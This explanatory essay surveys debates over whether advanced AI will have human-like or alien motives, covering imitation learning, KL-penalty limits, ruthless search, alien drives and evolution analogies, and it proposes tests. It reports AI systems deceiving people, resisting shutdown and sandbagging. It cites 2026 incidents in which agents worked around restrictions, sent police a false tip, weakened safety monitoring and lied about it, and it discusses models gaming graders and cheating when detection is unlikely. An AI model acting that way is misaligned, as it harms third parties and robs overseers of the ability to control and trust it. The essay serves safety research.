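A powerful AI's most important decisions are whether to tell the truth, whether to seek power, and whether to let people correct it or switch it off. Evidence about how people make such decisions is only partly reassuring. Most people care about others even when nobody is watching. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2025 that people generally resist anyone who tries to kill them or forcibly change their values. So an AI with fully human motives might be kind and still refuse to let anyone switch it off.

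### Would a good imitator seize power?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had such control. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would be a very bad imitator.

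An earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), gives a mathematical version of the argument. Its imitator asks a human demonstrator what to do, less and less often as it learns. The paper proves an upper limit on how likely an event is with the imitator in charge, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time.

Some object that nobody has ever had the chance to dominate everyone else, so history doesn't show what people would do with it. Defenders reply that even a tyrant wants subjects, and that many imitators would restrain each other. This reply addresses the risk of extinction better than the risk of tyranny. The risk also depends on the number of imitations. Suppose one person in a million would attempt something catastrophic if they could. Among a million accurate imitations of different people, the chance of at least one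 such attempt is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Other objections are that training might not produce an imitator. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule. For a powerful AI, the best possible way could include seizing control. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever behaved like that. People may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't take over the world to make sure it is good, and a capable learner would learn this difference.

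A network might also contain a hidden planner that imitates people during training and waits for a chance to pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would do nothing useful during training except approve the imitation, so training should gradually replace it with something simpler that always approves. They admit this is not conclusive, because it depends partly on the network's design.

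They also consider a model that continues a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a model that imitates the author wouldn't either. This reply is less convincing now that AI systems write so much of the text that newer models learn from.

Most importantly, the argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning or agents that plan far ahead. Cohen and Hutter consider these much more dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learners tied to a base model that only predicts. The tie is a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions, so training maximises

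reward − β Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to each action, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

If the trained model always takes an action that has a one-in-a-thousand probability under the base model, the penalty is 6.9β. For a one-in-a-billion action, the penalty is 20.7β. The penalty is therefore only three times as large for an action that is a million times less likely to be human behaviour, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Cohen and colleagues show that such a penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent. Part of the difficulty is that people's behaviour in a new situation is uncertain, so a model that predicts it gives some probability even to actions that no person would take.

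### Why a search for results might be ruthless

Byrnes, who proposed the thought experiment about language models sealed in a box, also thinks that AIs that imitate people are not ruthless by default. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that superintelligent AI will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. By "ruthless" he means it would lie or kill whenever doing so served its goals.

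An AI couldn't run an innovative company for years or invent a new science by acting at random. He sees only two realistic explanations for how it would find the rare actions that work. Either it imitates people who know what to do, or it wants a certain result and searches for actions that lead to it.

He argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence must rely on search. But an AI that searches for whatever achieves a goal will use any means available. If the goal is to make a person happy, it may forcibly drug them. If it is punished for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

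People also search for ways to reach their goals, yet most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave us. He imagines a retired nurse, alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard. Nobody will ever know what she does, yet he expects more than 90% of people in her place to comfort their daughter. An AI would need some equivalent of these instincts, which he says nobody yet knows how to build.

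The first step of this argument is hard to dispute, but the claim that there are only two explanations is weaker. One commenter noted that people learn a lot from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Real systems, such as the models behind the proofs of 2026, also mix imitation with the pursuit of a goal.

The danger of a search also depends on what is being searched. A program can search ruthlessly for a valid proof without hurting anyone, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless AI to play chess or design chips. His argument applies to systems that choose actions in the world to bring about distant results. There is great demand for such systems, but an AI could be superhuman at mathematics without working this way.

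Another commenter doubted that training would favour ruthlessness even then, because cheats get caught. Suppose an AI gains 10 points if it cheats undetected and loses 100 if it is caught. Cheating then raises its expected score only if the chance of detection is below 10/110, or about 9%. Byrnes replies that a ruthless AI can follow the rules whenever detection is likely, and would then score at least as well as an honest one. Training based only on behaviour would therefore not favour the honest AI. This seems right if the AI can tell when it is safe to cheat. Tools that read a model's internal activity might catch it, but Byrnes warns that training against what they find could teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

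The same commenter argued that pretending to care about friends would eventually fail for a person, because people are good at reading each other and keeping up two stories takes effort. Byrnes thinks the effort is emotional, because people easily keep two stories apart when they discuss a television plot and then the actors. If he is right, findings about how human liars give themselves away may barely apply to an AI that feels no strain when it lies.

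### Could a persona guide the search?

Several commenters thought an AI could search for ways to get results and still have a good character. A model trained to play a kind, careful scientist might pursue discoveries with great determination but refuse to do anything dangerous. It could judge new experiences by its existing values, as people do, and check whether its plans fit its character. One commenter thought this would more likely than not produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence.

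Byrnes replied that the character would fade as the AI kept learning from its own ideas, which it would have to do in the sealed box. If an AI starts with some human text and adds the same amount of its own material every year, the human text will be 1% of the total after 99 years. The commenter suggested continuing the character training throughout. If that training makes up 5% of each year's material, its share of the total will stay close to 5%.

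But if character training is only 5% of the total and the other 95% rewards ruthless choices, it might affect only how the AI talks. Anthropic's evidence on how well character training lasts and generalises is mixed, and none of it covers anything like a century of independent learning. A persona therefore seems a plausible safeguard for an AI trained on human text and then with a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but a poor one for an AI that never learned from human text.

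### The case for alien drives

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect training to give AI a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training. On the book's website, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares this with how squirrels came to store nuts. Squirrels evolved an instinct to hoard rather than the ability to plan how to pass on their genes, because the instinct could arise much more easily and worked well enough. Training an AI likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves its score, even if that is a drive nobody intended.

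They think learning to predict people doesn't solve this problem. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page on the site, points out that an AI can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, and can imitate friendliness without being friendly.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that at least one drive in such a tangle probably has no natural limit, so the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. A superintelligence would also have options that never came up in training. People's taste for sweet and fatty food once helped them survive, and few would have guessed that it would lead to ice cream. An AI's drives could likewise lead to a future that it prefers and that has no people in it.

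### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith thinks current methods may well produce somewhat alien motives, but doubts that this makes disaster nearly certain. One reason is that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, so later training can build motives out of them. Evolution couldn't build a motive out of the concept of reproductive success, because early humans didn't have that concept. An AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but understanding it makes honesty easier to train as a motive.

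He also objects to counting only the bad cases. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted users, and many people took this as a sign that alignment is hard. If it was, then the rarity of such incidents among later assistants must count at least a little against that view, as must the many times assistants behave well in situations unlike their training. This is a fair point, although a model that hid its motives would also behave well.

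His main reply is that an AI doesn't need perfect motives if its job is to follow instructions safely. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If people asked this AI to reshape the world around its favourite values, a small difference could be disastrous. If schmonesty only makes the AI reject dishonest actions, the difference matters only when it actually faces one of those unusual cases. Similarly, image classifiers recognise cats differently from people but are still reliable on most new photographs.

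This works better for simple decisions than for ambitious ones. Suppose the AI's concept of honesty wrongly approves one plan in a thousand. If the AI checks one ordinary plan, it will rarely go wrong. If it searches a million plans for the most profitable one that it considers honest, it will wrongly approve about a thousand. The plan it chooses may well be one of these, because dishonesty is often profitable. Carlsmith recognises the problem and agrees that developers will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results. He places more hope in AI of intermediate ability, which would have fewer chances to take over and could help researchers find better methods.

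He concedes that alien motives make an AI harder to predict, because people can't easily tell how an unfamiliar concept will apply to a new case. He also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI that is smarter than people and has strange motives, though he thinks it might work.

Carlsmith calls an AI's motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, even if people don't have those motives. An AI that wanted only paperclips would count, as long as it meant by "paperclip" what we mean. So even if he is right about concepts, evidence about what people want may not predict what the AI wants.

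### Evolution or upbringing?

The argument about alien drives relies on the example of evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. If selection for one thing produced minds that want something else, training an AI might do the same.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this comparison wrongly treats humanity as a single system that trained in the ancestral environment and then behaved differently in the modern one. Each person starts learning afresh, so an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are more like two separate training runs on different data. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and its rewards, and each person acquired their values from experience. Pope considers this learning within a lifetime a much better guide to AI than evolution, though still not a very good one.

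Changing the comparison makes AI look safer. People who grow up loving dogs rarely stop caring about them when they become rich or powerful. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member, which suggests they come to value things other than the reward itself.

Pope also argues that human abilities grew so suddenly because culture let people pass on what they learned. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Before culture, almost everything people learned was lost when they died. AI developers don't discard their systems' learning this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind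 of jump in AI.

Pope's critics reply that evolution still provides some evidence. It would have been encouraging if people cared mainly about having as many descendants as possible, so it should be at least slightly discouraging that they don't. And if values depend on the details of each training run, every new AI trained on new data is another gamble. Pope himself thinks it is riskier for AI systems to keep refining their own training data, because this could move them away from human values.

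Even evolution's record is disputed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was a huge success by evolution's measure, because there are now so many people. That is true so far, but a large population doesn't show that people want what evolution selected for.

Learning within a lifetime seems the closer comparison because, like AI training, it changes one system through experience. But it has a serious weakness as evidence about AI, because nearly all people have similar innate social drives. Billions of people have grown up in very different circumstances, and their lives show how values vary with upbringing, but they show very little about what the same upbringing would do to a learner without those drives.

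Natural selection didn't make AI, which removes one reason to expect it to seek power, but other reasons remain. A model could copy power-seeking from the many ambitious people in its training text. It could also seek power because money, influence and continued operation help with almost any long-term goal. *The Selfish Machine* describes the view of some optimists, who argue that AI will be less dangerous than people because digital systems that didn't evolve have no reason to develop a human-like desire for dominance.

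### Does recorded misbehaviour look human?

By 2025, AI systems had deceived people in tests, resisted shutdown and deliberately underperformed. Carlsmith, writing that year, found that they mostly did so for reasons a person could understand, such as finishing a task, being helpful or staying in character. In some cases they may have valued survival or power for its own sake. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had pursued a truly strange long-term goal, though some of the AIs' written reasoning seemed alien to him.

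The incidents of 2026 mostly fit this description. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. Usually it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

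The same month, ABC News reported that OpenAI agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

It would be a mistake to infer human motives from these incidents. Much of this behaviour resembles that of an overeager employee who bends rules to finish a job and lies about it afterwards, but training that rewards finished tasks would produce it even if no human had ever acted this way. Inferring human fatigue from a model's errors late in a long task would be a similar mistake.

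Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026 concerns this second explanation. Forbes Australia reports that he told a Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Students do this too, but most care about their friends and fear disgrace. A model could learn to seek high scores without learning either restraint.

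To help separate the explanations, researchers could give a model a task that a restriction blocks, and vary whether anyone will grade the result and whether getting around the restriction would hurt someone. A model that behaves like a well-meaning but overeager worker should stop when the harm is clear, whether or not its work will be graded. A model that pursues only a high score should ignore the harm unless it affects the grade. The results would be hard to interpret if the model suspected a test, since it might assume that somebody was grading it whatever the researchers said.

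### What each view predicts

If Cohen and Hutter are right, the danger should depend more on how developers train an AI than on how capable it is. A very capable model trained only to imitate people should almost never try to seize power, while a less capable one trained to get results over long periods might. Christiano's concern leads to the more immediate prediction that models will cheat more as they get more reinforcement learning with imperfect grading, especially where the graders are easiest to fool, and that even models with a pleasant manner may cheat.

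People who trust in personas would expect misbehaviour to keep resembling that of a recognisable character, and to respond to character training even in unfamiliar work. Carlsmith's view allows for stranger failures. He hopes that AI of intermediate ability will follow instructions about as reliably as the assistants of 2025 did. Occasional odd behaviour would be consistent with this hope, but frequent attempts to gain power for goals no person would recognise would be evidence against it.

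Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if an AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a language model went through so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning became unreadable in any language, and it still wasn't ruthless. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the base model had essentially no chance of producing, however cleverly researchers sampled from it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the proofs of 2026 meet that last condition.

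Yudkowsky and Soares expect good behaviour to break down when an AI gains options far outside its training. Researchers can test milder versions of this by giving models unfamiliar powers in a simulation. But the most important prediction is about an AI with a real chance to take over, and by the time anyone could check that prediction, it might be too late to correct the AI.
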